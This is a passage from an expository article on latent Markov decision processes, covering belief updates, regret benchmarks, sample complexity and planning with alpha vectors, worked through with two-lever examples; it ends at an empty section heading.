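# Latent Markov decision processes: learning and acting when the environment is drawn from a hidden set

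## What is a latent Markov decision process?

A latent Markov decision process, or latent MDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that acts in one of several possible environments without knowing which. The environment is drawn at random from a finite set at the start of each episode and stays the same until the episode ends. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that moves around a city and has no weather sensors. Rain changes the pavement, so the same motor command has different results on wet and dry days, and the robot has to infer the weather from the results of its own movements.

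The latent Markov decision process comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. Ecologists, operations researchers and computer scientists who verify control systems have also arrived at versions of it. The model formalizes the practical question of what an agent trained across many environments should do when it starts work in one it cannot identify in advance.

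### States, actions and episodes

A latent Markov decision process is built from ordinary Markov decision processes (MDPs). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes an MDP as a loop in which the environment presents a state, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. One complete run is an episode, and the number of steps in it, H, is the horizon. With S possible states and A possible actions, an MDP consists of a distribution over starting states and, for each state-action pair, the probabilities of every next state and every reward.

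The process is "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current state and the time step, while a history-dependent policy may use everything the agent has seen in the episode. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) notes that an agent in an ordinary MDP can restrict itself to policies that read the current state "without loss of optimality". This no longer holds when the environment is hidden, which causes much of the difficulty of latent MDPs.

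### The definition

*RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) defines a latent Markov decision process as a set of M Markov decision processes (MDPs) with the same states and actions. Each MDP m has its own transition probabilities Tₘ(s′ | s, a), reward probabilities Rₘ(r | s, a), starting distribution νₘ and weight wₘ. The weights add up to one.

1. Chance draws an environment m with probability wₘ. The index m is the context.
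2. Environment m produces a starting state from νₘ.
3. At each of the H steps the agent sees the state and chooses an action, and environment m produces the reward and the next state.
4. The episode ends without any disclosure of m, and the next one begins with a fresh, independent draw.

The agent wants a single policy π with the highest average reward across the draws. If Vₘ(π) is the total reward that π collects on average in environment m, the quantity to maximise is

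V(π) = w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π) + … + w_M V_M(π).

The hidden-context optimum is the largest value that any history-dependent policy can achieve. A policy that achieves it can still do badly in an environment that is rare enough.

Papers define the model slightly differently. Kwon and colleagues let the rewards be random and differ between environments. Chen and colleagues assume that the reward function is known and only the transitions differ, and they point out that including the latest reward in the next state converts random rewards to their setting.

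### Belief, and an example with two levers

An agent that knows the set of environments and the weights can keep a running probability for each environment. This is its belief. Kwon and colleagues write the update in two parts. The first state already carries some evidence, so the belief starts at

b₁(m) = wₘ νₘ(s₁) / Σⱼ wⱼ νⱼ(s₁).

After each step the agent multiplies its belief in every environment by the probability which that environment gave to what just happened, and rescales so that the total is one:

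bₜ₊₁(m) = bₜ(m) Tₘ(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) Rₘ(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) / Σⱼ bₜ(j) Tⱼ(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) Rⱼ(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ).

This is Bayes' rule. The agent's own choice of action does not appear as evidence, because the agent made that choice without knowing m.

A very small example of a latent MDP has one state and two levers. In environment 1, the left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and the right lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.25. In environment 2, these probabilities are swapped. The two environments are equally likely, so the belief in environment 1 starts at 0.5.

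Suppose the agent pulls the left lever and wins. Environment 1 gave this a probability of 0.75 and environment 2 gave it 0.25, so the new belief in environment 1 is

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.75.

A second win on the left lifts the belief in environment 1 to (0.75 × 0.75) / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.9. If the second pull had lost instead, the belief would have returned to 0.5. With these numbers, a loss on the right lever is as strong evidence for environment 1 as a win on the left, so the agent learns equally from either lever. In most latent MDPs, some actions reveal more than others, and the most revealing action may yield little reward.

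The example also shows why memory matters. A memoryless policy wins each pull with probability 0.5, because each lever pays 0.5 on average across the two environments. An agent that stays with a lever after a win and switches after a loss wins its second pull with probability 0.625, because a guess at the environment based on the first pull is right three times out of four.

Theorists usually measure how different two environments are by total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. When the agent pulls the left lever, it wins with probability 0.75 in one environment and 0.25 in the other, so the distance is 0.5. If an agent initially considers two environments equally likely, its best guess after one observation is right with probability one half plus half the distance, here 0.75. The observation gives no information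 about the environment when the distance is 0 and identifies it with certainty when the distance is 1. Chen and colleagues call a latent MDP δ-strongly separated when, for every state and action, the transition distributions of every pair of environments are at least δ apart in total variation. The two-lever example has δ = 0.5 if each payoff is recorded as part of the next state.

### Two kinds of ignorance

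The belief calculation assumed that the agent knows the numbers 0.75 and 0.25. Often it does not, and then it knows neither which environment applies in this episode nor what the possible environments are.

By comparing many episodes, the agent gradually learns the M environments and their weights. But at the start of each new episode, it doesn't know which environment has been drawn. However well it knows the two levers, its belief starts at 0.5 again, and it has to use its first pulls to find out which one it is in.

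Brunskill and Li (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm around this division. In the first phase, the agent explores each task as if it were new, and the algorithm then groups tasks with similar estimated parameters into a small number of candidate models. In the second phase, the agent starts each new task with these candidates and eliminates the ones that predict its observations badly. Picking a model from a short list generally takes less data than estimating a whole MDP from nothing, but the agent must do it again for every task. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, compared their agent with one that always knows the context. The shortfall, or regret, keeps growing in proportion to the number of episodes, because the agent collects less reward in each new episode until it has identified the context.

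An agent learns about the set of environments from correlations within episodes, so it needs episodes long enough to contain them. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the two levers records the average payoff of each over thousands of episodes. Both averages come out at 0.5, as they would for two fair coins. But within an episode, after one win on the left lever, a second pull on the left wins with probability 0.625. If episodes lasted a single pull, no amount of data would reveal that there were two environments, though knowing this would not help the agent earn more reward.

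Researchers study planning and learning as separate problems, distinguished by what the agent doesn't know. Planning means finding a good policy when the set of MDPs and their weights are known and only the draw is hidden. In learning, the agent must also discover the set.

### A hidden part that never changes

Latent MDPs are a special case of partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). In a POMDP, the environment has a true state with Markov dynamics, but the agent sees only an observation that depends on that state and may omit much of it. The agent can again keep a belief, this time over true states.

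Chen and colleagues explain how to write a latent MDP as a POMDP. The true state is a pair (s, m), where s is the visible state and m is the context. From (s, m), the process moves only to pairs (s′, m) with the same m, using the transition probabilities of environment m. The agent observes s but not m. The POMDP has the same policies as the latent MDP, and they earn the same rewards.

Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012) note in *MOMDPs* that the transition matrix of the hidden variable is the identity matrix, so the variable stays fixed from step to step. In a general POMDP, the agent updates its belief by first predicting how the hidden state may have changed since the last step and then weighing the new observation. A latent MDP doesn't need the prediction. If the two levers instead swapped roles with probability 0.1 between pulls, an agent with a belief of 0.9 would have to lower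 it to 0.82 before the next pull, and old wins would gradually lose their value as evidence. In a latent MDP, a win on the first step counts as much as a win on the last. The agent can find out which environment it is in, but no action can change it.

The belief is also small. One test problem from Chadès and colleagues has 81 visible states and two models. Treated as a general POMDP, it has 162 states and a belief with 162 entries, whereas a latent MDP needs only the visible state and a belief with two entries.

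Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, note another benefit of their closely related model. Once the hidden part is known, the model becomes an ordinary MDP, which standard methods can solve. Several questions about whether a controller can meet a goal over an unlimited run have no general algorithm for POMDPs. Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, gave algorithms for these questions when there are only two environments, and some of the algorithms run in polynomial time.

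Still, Chadès and colleagues proved that even with this restriction, planning over a finite horizon stays in the same worst-case complexity class as planning in a general POMDP. The restriction even has a disadvantage for learning. Kwon and colleagues observe that many methods for learning POMDPs need at least as many possible observations as hidden states, so that a single observation carries enough information about the hidden state. A latent MDP has S visible states and S × M true ones, so it does not meet that condition.

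The restriction also makes the model less realistic. The weather can change during the robot's trip, and a patient's physiology can change during treatment. *Ada-Diffuser* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2026) models a context that evolves from step to step, such as a wind that changes while a simulated robot runs. This model is not a latent MDP as defined here, and bounds that rely on an unchanging context do not apply to it without further argument.

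### Neighbouring models

Four other models look similar enough to cause confusion.

In most current papers, the agent in a contextual MDP sees the context. In *Eluder-based Regret for Stochastic Contextual MDPs* (2022), for example, the agent observes the context at the start of each episode before choosing a policy. The agent doesn't need a belief about the context, and the difficulty is generalising across a context space that may be enormous. The name can be confusing, because *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015), by Hallak and colleagues, deals mostly with the case where the context is hidden.

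A Bayes-adaptive MDP describes an agent that faces one MDP with unknown dynamics and starts from a prior over those dynamics. As Doshi-Velez and Konidaris summarise it, the agent treats the unknown transition function as a hidden part of the state, so learning becomes planning in a POMDP. A latent MDP with a known set of MDPs fits this description, with a prior that puts all its weight on M points. Usually, though, the prior in a Bayes-adaptive MDP spreads over a continuum and lets each transition probability vary independently. If the two levers had independent unknown payoffs, the agent would learn nothing about the right lever from a win on the left, but in the latent MDP it learns a great deal because, as Hallak and colleagues remark, fixing one transition in a finite set of environments fixes all the others.

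Doshi-Velez and Konidaris's hidden-parameter MDP falls between the two. A few hidden numbers determine its dynamics. Their examples are the length of a bat the agent has to swing, the amount of liquid in a cup, and the handling of an unfamiliar car. As in a latent MDP, these parameters are drawn from a prior at the start of each task and stay fixed until it ends. But they can take a continuous range of values, whereas a latent MDP has M separate environments with none in between. Because the dynamics vary smoothly with the parameters, experience with a long bat and a short one helps with a bat of medium length.

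A latent bandit is a latent MDP with a single state, and the two levers are an example. *Latent Order Bandits* (2026) credits the model to work by Maillard and Mannor in 2014. In *Latent Bandits Revisited* (2020), Hong, Kveton and colleagues apply it to recommender systems, where the hidden state is a user's intent or taste and stays the same for a session. They assume that the platform has already learned the set offline from past users, so it only has to identify the current user's state. In a bandit, a bad pull lowers only that pull's reward, and the next pull offers the same choices. In a latent MDP with several states, a wrong move can take the agent somewhere it cannot return from, or into a region where all the environments behave alike and it can learn nothing further.

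### One model, many names

The same structure has appeared under at least half a dozen names, and the names follow the uses.

Chadès and colleagues called the latent MDP a hidden-model MDP and intended it for conservation. In their example, managers of a threatened population of Gouldian finches in the Kimberley region of Australia could choose among four actions against threats such as fire, grazing and feral cats. Four experts each supplied a different model of how the birds would respond. Before the name existed, ecologists had long handled such problems by assuming that the true dynamics were one of a few candidate models. *Cost-Bounded Active Classification Using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) later used the term for problems in which the agent's goal is to tell the models apart within a budget.

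Brunskill and Li wrote about multi-task reinforcement learning with tutoring systems in mind, where the system teaches one student after another and each student belongs to one of a few types. They also had similar marketing and medical systems in mind. Hallak and colleagues' contextual MDP was motivated by the problem of adapting a large website's pages to a visitor about whom nothing is known yet.

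Operations researchers came to the model from conflicting data. *Computation of weighted sums of rewards for concurrent MDPs* treats the environments as scenarios for operating a system and looks for one policy that does well on a weighted sum of their rewards. Steimle (2019), in *Stochastic Dynamic Optimization Under Ambiguity*, introduced the multi-model MDP for medical decisions, with a case study on blood pressure and cholesterol treatment, where published models of cardiovascular risk disagree. Steimle distinguishes two versions. The adaptive problem, in which the decision maker may respond to what the observations suggest about the right model, is the latent MDP with a history-dependent policy. In the non-adaptive problem, the decision maker has to commit to a strategy beforehand. Kwon and colleagues used the name "latent MDP" in a 2021 paper that lists several of the earlier names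 as referring to the same framework.

The weights mean different things in these uses. For students, website visitors and rainy days, wₘ is a frequency, and a new model is drawn each time. For the finches, there is one population and one true model, and the weights express how much credence each expert deserves. The belief update is the same in both cases, but learning the set over many episodes makes sense only for frequencies, because the finch managers never get a second draw.

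Raskin and Sankur's multiple-environment MDP goes further and puts no weights on the environments. Their motivating case is a treatment guideline for two populations of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart, and they ask for one strategy that meets a guaranteed level in both. Suppose the agent pulls a lever once. Always pulling left wins with probability 0.75 in environment 1 and 0.25 in environment 2, while choosing the lever by coin flip wins with probability 0.5 in each. With equal weights, the two policies have the same average, but the coin flip is clearly better for someone who wants a guarantee in every environment. Raskin and Sankur also give an example in which only a randomising strategy achieves probability 0.5 in both environments.

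More recent work under this name also hides part of the state. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) starts, like the finch study, from experts who disagree, but optimises for the worst case instead of weighing them against each other. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) keeps the rule that one environment is in force from start to finish. A result from this line of work may therefore recommend a different policy from a result about latent MDPs, even when both concern the same set of environments.

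## What does regret measure here, and what does it cost not to know the environment?

Regret is how much less reward an agent earns than a benchmark. In an ordinary MDP, the usual benchmark is the best policy for that MDP, which an agent can follow once it has learned the MDP well enough. A latent MDP has two natural benchmarks, and the agent usually cannot match one of them, however much it learns.

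### Two benchmarks

The informed optimum is the average reward of an agent that is told the environment at the start of every episode. If V*ₘ is the most that any policy can collect on average in environment m, then

informed optimum = w₁V*₁ + w₂V*₂ + … + w_M V*_M.

The other benchmark is the hidden-context optimum, V*. It must come from a single policy, whereas the informed agent can use a different one in each environment, so the informed optimum is always at least as high.

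In a version of the two-lever example with ten pulls per episode, the good lever always pays 1 and the bad lever never pays. The informed optimum is 10. An agent that doesn't know the environment guesses right on its first pull half the time. After that pull it knows which lever is good, so it wins the other nine, and the hidden-context optimum is 9.5. The best memoryless policy earns only 5, because the lever it chooses at any given pull is the good one in just one of the two environments.

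The hidden-context optimum is 0.5 per episode below the informed optimum here, so not knowing the context loses 500 over 1,000 episodes. No amount of learning can recover this loss, because the environment is drawn anew each episode.

Decision analysts have an older name for the same quantity, the expected value of perfect information. *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* (2013) defines it as the expected payoff of deciding after learning an uncertain variable, minus the expected payoff of deciding beforehand. In a latent MDP, the variable is the context and the decision is a whole policy, including how to react to evidence.

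The figure therefore depends on which policies are allowed. Demiray, Güneş and Örmeci (2020), in *Modeling and Optimizing Resource Allocation Decisions through Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, measured the value of perfect information when a manager allocates scarce places in a programme for chronically ill patients. The manager fixes the strategy at the start and can't revise it as evidence about the right model comes in. The same restriction in the lever example would give a value of 10 − 5 = 5, of which 4.5 comes from being unable to revise the strategy and 0.5 from the hidden context.

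### Splitting the loss

Let πₖ be the policy that a learning agent uses in episode k. Its average loss against the informed optimum splits into two parts:

informed optimum − V(πₖ) = (informed optimum − V*) + (V* − V(πₖ)).

The first bracket is the loss from the context being hidden, which is the same in every episode. The second is the learning loss, which can shrink to zero as the agent learns the set of environments. The learning regret is the sum of the learning loss over K episodes. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) states this split for any prior over MDPs, using the optimal policy for the prior as the intermediate benchmark.

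Suppose an agent starts knowing nothing about the always-or-never levers. It pulls at random for 100 episodes, notices the pattern, and from then on stays with a lever that wins and leaves one that loses. Its learning regret reaches 450 and stops growing, but its loss against the informed optimum keeps growing, from 950 after 1,000 episodes to 5,450 after 10,000.

Published regret bounds for latent MDPs nearly always cover only learning regret. *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (Zhou, Wang and Du, 2023) states that its benchmark policy "also does not know the context". If such a bound shows that regret per episode tends to zero, the agent's reward in the lever example approaches 9.5, not 10.

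Hallak and colleagues are the exception, since they measure regret against the informed agent. They mentioned the solution of the corresponding POMDP as another possible benchmark and left redefining regret to later work. Their claim that this regret always grows linearly is slightly too strong, since an agent loses no reward by not knowing the environment if one policy is best in every environment or if the first state reveals the context.

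The informed optimum is a fair benchmark when the agent can see the context. *Near-Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual MDPs* (2026) measures regret against it in such a model, and this regret can grow more slowly than the number of episodes.

It can also work as a target when the agent stays in one environment for a long time. Hong and colleagues measure regret against the best choice for the user's true hidden state, over rounds with the same user. The agent gradually identifies the user, so its losses become rarer. If the user changed every few rounds, the agent would repeat its early losses with each new user. *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) reports both kinds of comparison for agents that face a series of related tasks. It measures regret within each task against the best policy for that task, and regret across tasks against an agent that knows only the distribution the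 tasks come from.

### Levers that pay only some of the time

With the original levers, which pay with probability 0.75 and 0.25, one pull is no longer enough to identify the environment. Over ten pulls, the best policy that knows the environment earns 7.5 on average, while a memoryless policy again earns 5.

Whichever lever the agent pulls, the result points to the true environment with probability 0.75, so the agent has no reason to give up reward for information. Its best policy is to pull the better lever for the environment that most results so far point to, and to choose at random when there is a tie.

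After three results, the majority is right with probability 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.844. After two, the majority is right with probability 0.75² = 0.5625, and the results are tied with probability 0.375. Half of the ties lead to the right choice, so the choice is right with probability 0.75, the same as after one result. An even-numbered result never improves the choice, because it can only create a tie or confirm a lead.

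If q is the probability that the agent picks the better lever, it wins the pull with probability 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.5q.

| Pull | Results seen so far | Chance of picking the better lever | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| 4 and 5 | 3 and 4 | 0.844 | 0.672 |
| 6 and 7 | 5 and 6 | 0.896 | 0.698 |
| 8 and 9 | 7 and 8 | 0.929 | 0.715 |
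| 10 | 9 | 0.951 | 0.726 |

The ten chances of winning add up to about 6.65. Not knowing the context therefore lowers the expected number of wins by about 0.85 per episode, or 855 over 1,000 episodes. This loss is larger than with the always-or-never levers because the agent makes about 1.7 wrong pulls per episode instead of 0.5, even though each wrong pull now loses only 0.5 wins on average instead of 1.

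### What makes the price large

Slow identification is one cause. Suppose the better lever pays with probability (1 + δ)/2 and the worse one with probability (1 − δ)/2, so that δ is the separation between the two environments. The agent's lead in evidence for the true environment is then a random walk that goes up with probability (1 + δ)/2 and down otherwise. The agent picks the wrong lever whenever the lead is negative, and half the time when it is zero. Over an unlimited episode, this happens 1/(2δ²) times on average. Each wrong pull costs δ, so the price approaches

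1/(2δ²) × δ = 1/(2δ).

This is 0.5 for the always-or-never levers, 1 for the 0.75/0.25 levers and 5 for levers that give a reward with probability 0.55 and 0.45. In an episode of ten pulls, however, the loss for the last pair is only about 0.42, because even an agent that guesses on every pull loses 0.5. Environments that are hard to tell apart cause large losses only when episodes are long enough for small differences to add up.

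Regret can also grow with the number of environments, M. *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti and Tamar, 2024) studies an agent that knows the whole set of environments and stays in one of them for many episodes without knowing which it is. The paper assumes that any two environments behave differently for at least one state and action. Even so, it constructs cases in which the loss against the informed agent grows at least in proportion to M, and also with the logarithm of the number of episodes. This loss is measured in the worst environment, whereas the price of hidden context is an average.

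*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) bounds the loss from a hidden state in any POMDP, and the bound depends on how quickly the belief becomes concentrated. Translated to a latent MDP, the paper's policy draws an environment at random from its current belief and acts as an informed agent would act there. At each step, the belief assigns some probability to environments other than the most likely one. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, the policy loses at most twice the sum of these probabilities, each averaged over what the agent may have seen. The best hidden-context policy does at least as well, so the same bound applies to its loss. The bound can be very loose. With the always-or-never levers, the first pull alone contributes 0.5 to the sum, so the bound is at least 1, the maximum total reward, but the agent actually loses a twentieth of that.

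Testing which environment is in force can also mean giving up reward. Suppose we add a third lever to the 0.75/0.25 pair that never gives a reward but lights a lamp showing which environment is in force. An agent that pulls it first earns nothing on that pull and 0.75 on average on each of the other nine, for a total of 6.75. This beats the 6.65 possible without the lamp, and the loss from not knowing the environment at the start falls to 0.75. If lighting the lamp took two pulls, the agent would earn only 6 this way and would do better to learn from the ordinary levers.

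An informed agent never touches the lamp, because it has nothing to find out. Song and colleagues note that training an agent to imitate an informed expert doesn't encourage it to take actions whose only purpose is to gather information. Mutti and Tamar give the example of lighting a torch before crossing unknown terrain in the dark.

Not knowing the environment loses the agent the most reward when an early move can't be undone. If the first pull in the always-or-never lever example permanently disables the other lever, the informed agent still earns 10. An uninformed agent picks the good lever half the time and earns 10, and otherwise it earns nothing. The hidden-context optimum drops from 9.5 to 5, so the loss rises from 0.5 to 5. The first pull still reveals the environment, but the agent can no longer use the information. The loss also grows with episode length because it is always half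 of the available reward, whereas with both levers working it stays at 0.5 for any length. If the agent could light a lamp before committing, its reward would rise from 5 to 9.

In Mutti and Tamar's setting, the environment stays the same across episodes, and the agent returns to the starting state at the beginning of each one. A bad first move ruins one episode, but the agent can use what it learned in the next. In a latent MDP, the environment is redrawn each episode, so the agent can't carry that knowledge over.

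The expected loss from not knowing the environment also depends on the weights. If the always-or-never levers are in environment 1 with probability w, the agent's first guess is wrong with probability min(w, 1 − w), which is also the expected loss. At w = 0.9, it is only 0.1. In general, according to Kleine Buening and colleagues, the hidden-context optimum is a convex function of the weights, and the informed optimum is a straight line on or above it. The two are equal when one environment is certain.

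### Regret with an imperfect planner

An agent can know the set of environments perfectly and still fall short of V*, because finding the best history-dependent policy may take too much computation. To keep this shortfall out of the regret, Kwon and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, assume a planning oracle. This is a subroutine that takes a fully specified latent MDP and returns a policy π with

V(π) ≥ ρ₁V* − ρ₂,

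where ρ₁ is between 0 and 1 and ρ₂ is at least 0. A perfect planner has ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = 0. They then define regret over K episodes as

Regret(K) = Σₖ [(ρ₁V* − ρ₂) − V(πₖ)].

This lowers the benchmark to the value the planner is guaranteed to achieve. The regret then excludes a loss of (1 − ρ₁)V* + ρ₂ per episode, which doesn't shrink with experience.

One of the paper's examples is point-based value iteration, which plans over a grid of possible beliefs. With grid spacing d, it has ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = dH². For episodes of ten steps (H = 10), keeping the allowance ρ₂ down to 0.1 requires a spacing of 0.001. The running time grows exponentially with the number of environments.

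The other example is a planner that returns the best memoryless policy, for which ρ₁ = 1/M and ρ₂ = 0. The informed optimum is a sum of M terms wₘV*ₘ, so the largest term is at least 1/M of the total. If rewards are never negative, a policy that is optimal for that term's environment earns at least this much on average. An ordinary MDP always has a memoryless optimal policy, so the best memoryless policy earns at least this much too. With the always-or-never levers, the best memoryless policy earns 5 and the hidden-context optimum is 9.5, so the guarantee can't be much better. The benchmark is 4.75, so this policy has negative regret.

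The choice of policy class can also hide this loss. Kwon and colleagues define V* as the maximum over a class Π, which may contain every history-dependent policy or only the memoryless ones. With the memoryless class, V* for the always-or-never levers is 5, so an agent that always pulls left has zero regret, even with a perfect planner. The same agent has a regret of 4.5 per episode if Π contains every history-dependent policy.

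A smaller policy class can be a more practical benchmark. Zhou and colleagues point out that storing a history-dependent policy can take exponential space, and they prove their results for any fixed class. But papers that use different classes can report the same regret bound for agents that earn very different rewards. *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* uses an even narrower benchmark, a particular learning algorithm given the correct prior. An agent that matches it may still fall short of the hidden-context optimum.

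### From sample complexity to regret

Instead of regret, some papers report sample complexity, the number of episodes an agent needs to find a policy within ε of the hidden-context optimum. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) states its result for general latent MDPs in this form, allowing all history-dependent policies.

Suppose that C/ε² episodes are enough, where C depends on the size of the problem but not on ε. An agent with K episodes ahead of it can explore first and then commit to the policy it has found. If each step pays at most 1, an exploratory episode loses at most H. Each later episode loses at most ε. As long as the exploration succeeds,

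learning regret ≤ HC/ε² + εK.

A smaller ε makes exploration longer and the remaining losses smaller. Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives −2HC/ε³ + K = 0, so the best choice is

ε = (2HC/K)^(1/3).

At this value, HC/ε² equals εK/2. The total is therefore

1.5 εK = 1.5 (2HC)^(1/3) K^(2/3).

With H = 10, C = 100 and K = 1,000,000 episodes, the agent should choose ε of about 0.126 and explore for about 6,300 episodes. This gives a regret bound of about 189,000, or 0.19 per episode. If K becomes eight times larger, the total bound becomes four times larger and the bound per episode halves.

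*Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) states that in ordinary MDPs, if the sample complexity grows as 1/ε^β, exploring and then committing gives regret of order K^(β/(1+β)). For example, an algorithm that needs 1/ε⁴ samples has regret of order K^(4/5).

They also convert regret into sample complexity. Suppose an algorithm has regret of at most B√K after K episodes. Its policies then lose at most B/√K per episode on average, so a policy picked at random from the K episodes loses at most 3B/√K with probability at least two thirds. This bound falls to ε after 9B²/ε² episodes. Regret of order √K therefore gives sample complexity of order 1/ε², but converting that back gives only a weaker regret bound, of order K^(2/3).

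Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) proved in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that this gap is real by showing that an algorithm can satisfy a 1/ε² guarantee and still have regret of order K^(2/3). This can happen because the guarantee concerns a single ε, and many algorithms designed for it stop learning once their policy is good enough.

Their remedy is a guarantee that holds for every ε at once, which they call uniform-PAC, after the older term "probably approximately correct". Suppose that for every ε, at most C/ε² episodes lose more than ε. Then the k-th worst episode loses at most √(C/k), and summing over K episodes gives a total loss of at most 2√(CK). With C = 100 and a million episodes, this is 20,000 instead of 189,000. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same argument to turn uniform-PAC results into regret bounds.

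### Why √K is the usual target

Regret of order √K is the usual target because no algorithm can guarantee slower growth on every problem. Suppose two policies differ by Δ in average reward per episode. Because the rewards are random, the agent needs on the order of 1/Δ² episodes to tell which policy is better. If Δ is about 1/√K, the agent can't reliably identify the better policy within K episodes. It may then use the worse one in a large share of them, for a total regret of about K × 1/√K = √K.

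Jin and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret of order √(H³SAK) for ordinary MDPs whose transition probabilities can change from step to step. An ordinary MDP is a latent MDP with M = 1, so the √K growth in this lower bound also applies to latent MDPs. Zhou and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that both grow as √K for latent MDPs in which the agent is told the context after each episode.

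An algorithm whose regret is of order √K can still make serious mistakes. The bound limits only the sum of the losses, and Dann and colleagues point out that the same sum can come from many small losses or a few severe ones. In their medical example, an algorithm with an optimal regret bound could keep giving some patients the worst possible treatment indefinitely, as long as it did so less and less often.

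## How should an agent act when the possible environments are known?

An agent that knows the possible environments and their probabilities still does not know which one it is in, so its plan has to specify an action for every history it might see.

Fortunately, the agent can forget most of the history. As Steimle shows, the current state and the belief together contain everything that matters for future reward. A planner can therefore work backwards from the last step, as in an ordinary MDP, with the belief added to the state. Let Vₜ(s, b) be the most reward an agent can expect from step t onwards in state s with belief b. Then

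Vₜ(s, b) = maxₐ Σₘ b(m) Σᵣ,ₛ′ Pₘ(r, s′ | s, a) [r + Vₜ₊₁(s′, b′)],

where Pₘ(r, s′ | s, a) is the probability of reward r and next state s′ in environment m, and b′ is the belief after Bayes' rule. The difficulty is that there are infinitely many beliefs, so no table can list a value for each.

### One value per environment

Suppose we fix a plan for all the remaining steps, including how the agent reacts to each outcome. The plan has some average reward α(m) in each environment m. This list of M numbers is an alpha vector. An agent with belief b expects the plan to earn

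b(1)α(1) + b(2)α(2) + … + b(M)α(M),

and the value of the belief is the largest such average over all plans. The value function therefore consists of straight pieces, and a finite set of alpha vectors describes it exactly.

With two pulls left on the 0.75/0.25 levers, four plans matter:

| Plan | Wins in environment 1 | Wins in environment 2 | Best when the belief in environment 1 is |
|---|---|---|---|
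| Left twice | 1.5 | 0.5 | above 0.75 |
| Left, then stay after a win and switch after a loss | 1.375 | 0.875 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| Right, then stay after a win and switch after a loss | 0.875 | 1.375 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Right twice | 0.5 | 1.5 | below 0.25 |

The boundary is at 0.75 because a loss on the left takes a belief of 0.75 back to exactly 0.5. Above 0.75, the agent has no reason to switch even after a loss.

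None of the other four plans is best at any belief. One of them pulls each lever once and earns 1 in both environments. No single plan in the table beats it in both, but at every belief at least one plan in the table earns more. A planner can detect this with a linear program and discard the plan.

To build the vectors for one more step, the planner picks an action a and, for every possible outcome, a vector β from the step after it:

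α(m) = Σᵣ,ₛ′ Pₘ(r, s′ | s, a) [r + βᵣ,ₛ′(m)].

The entry for environment m depends only on other entries for environment m, because the context never changes. In a general POMDP, the sum would also run over all the hidden states the process could move to.

The number of plans grows extremely fast with the number of decisions. The two-lever problem has 2 plans for one pull, 8 for two, 128 for three and 2¹⁰²³ for ten. Discarding useless vectors at every step helps, but not always enough. Steimle tried an exact method of this kind on random problems with two states, two actions and two environments. With five decisions per episode, it took 89 seconds on average and over 19 minutes in the worst case.

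### Reward against information

An action earns an immediate reward and changes the agent's belief about which environment it is in. Because the value function is convex in the belief, an observation can never lower the expected value of what follows, and it raises that value if it might change the agent's later choices. The best action maximises the sum of the expected immediate reward and the expected value of what follows, which may mean accepting less reward now.

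Lighting the lamp from the earlier example takes one pull and shows the agent which environment it is in. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many pulls remain and on the agent's belief. With n pulls left, lighting the lamp first earns 0.75(n − 1) on average. At a belief of 0.5, this beats using only the levers when at least seven pulls remain (4.50 against 4.49 with seven), but not with six (3.75 against 3.79). With ten pulls left and a belief of 0.9 in environment 1, always pulling left earns an average of 0.9 × 7.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 7, while lighting the lamp first earns 6.75.

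A common shortcut, the Q-MDP heuristic, leaves out the second effect. It first solves each environment as an ordinary MDP, which gives Qₘ(s, a), the reward from taking action a now and then acting optimally in environment m. The agent takes the action with the largest average Σₘ b(m)Qₘ(s, a). This takes little compute, but it assumes the agent will know the environment after the next step whichever action it takes, so the agent has no reason to give up reward for information. With ten pulls left and a belief of 0.5, either lever scores 0.5 + 9 × 0.75 = 7.25 and the lamp only 6.75, so the agent never lights the lamp.

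That mistake loses only about 0.1 wins, but the same assumption can lose much more. Suppose the always-or-never levers have no lamp, the first pull disables the other lever, and the agent can wait. With n steps left, the heuristic scores committing to a lever at n/2, since the guess is right half the time. It scores waiting at n − 1, because it assumes that the environment will be known at the next step. An agent with ten steps therefore waits until two are left and earns at most 1 on average, when committing at once would have earned an average of 5.

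The Q-MDP score is still a useful upper bound on the true value, because it assumes more information than the agent will have.

### How hard the problem is

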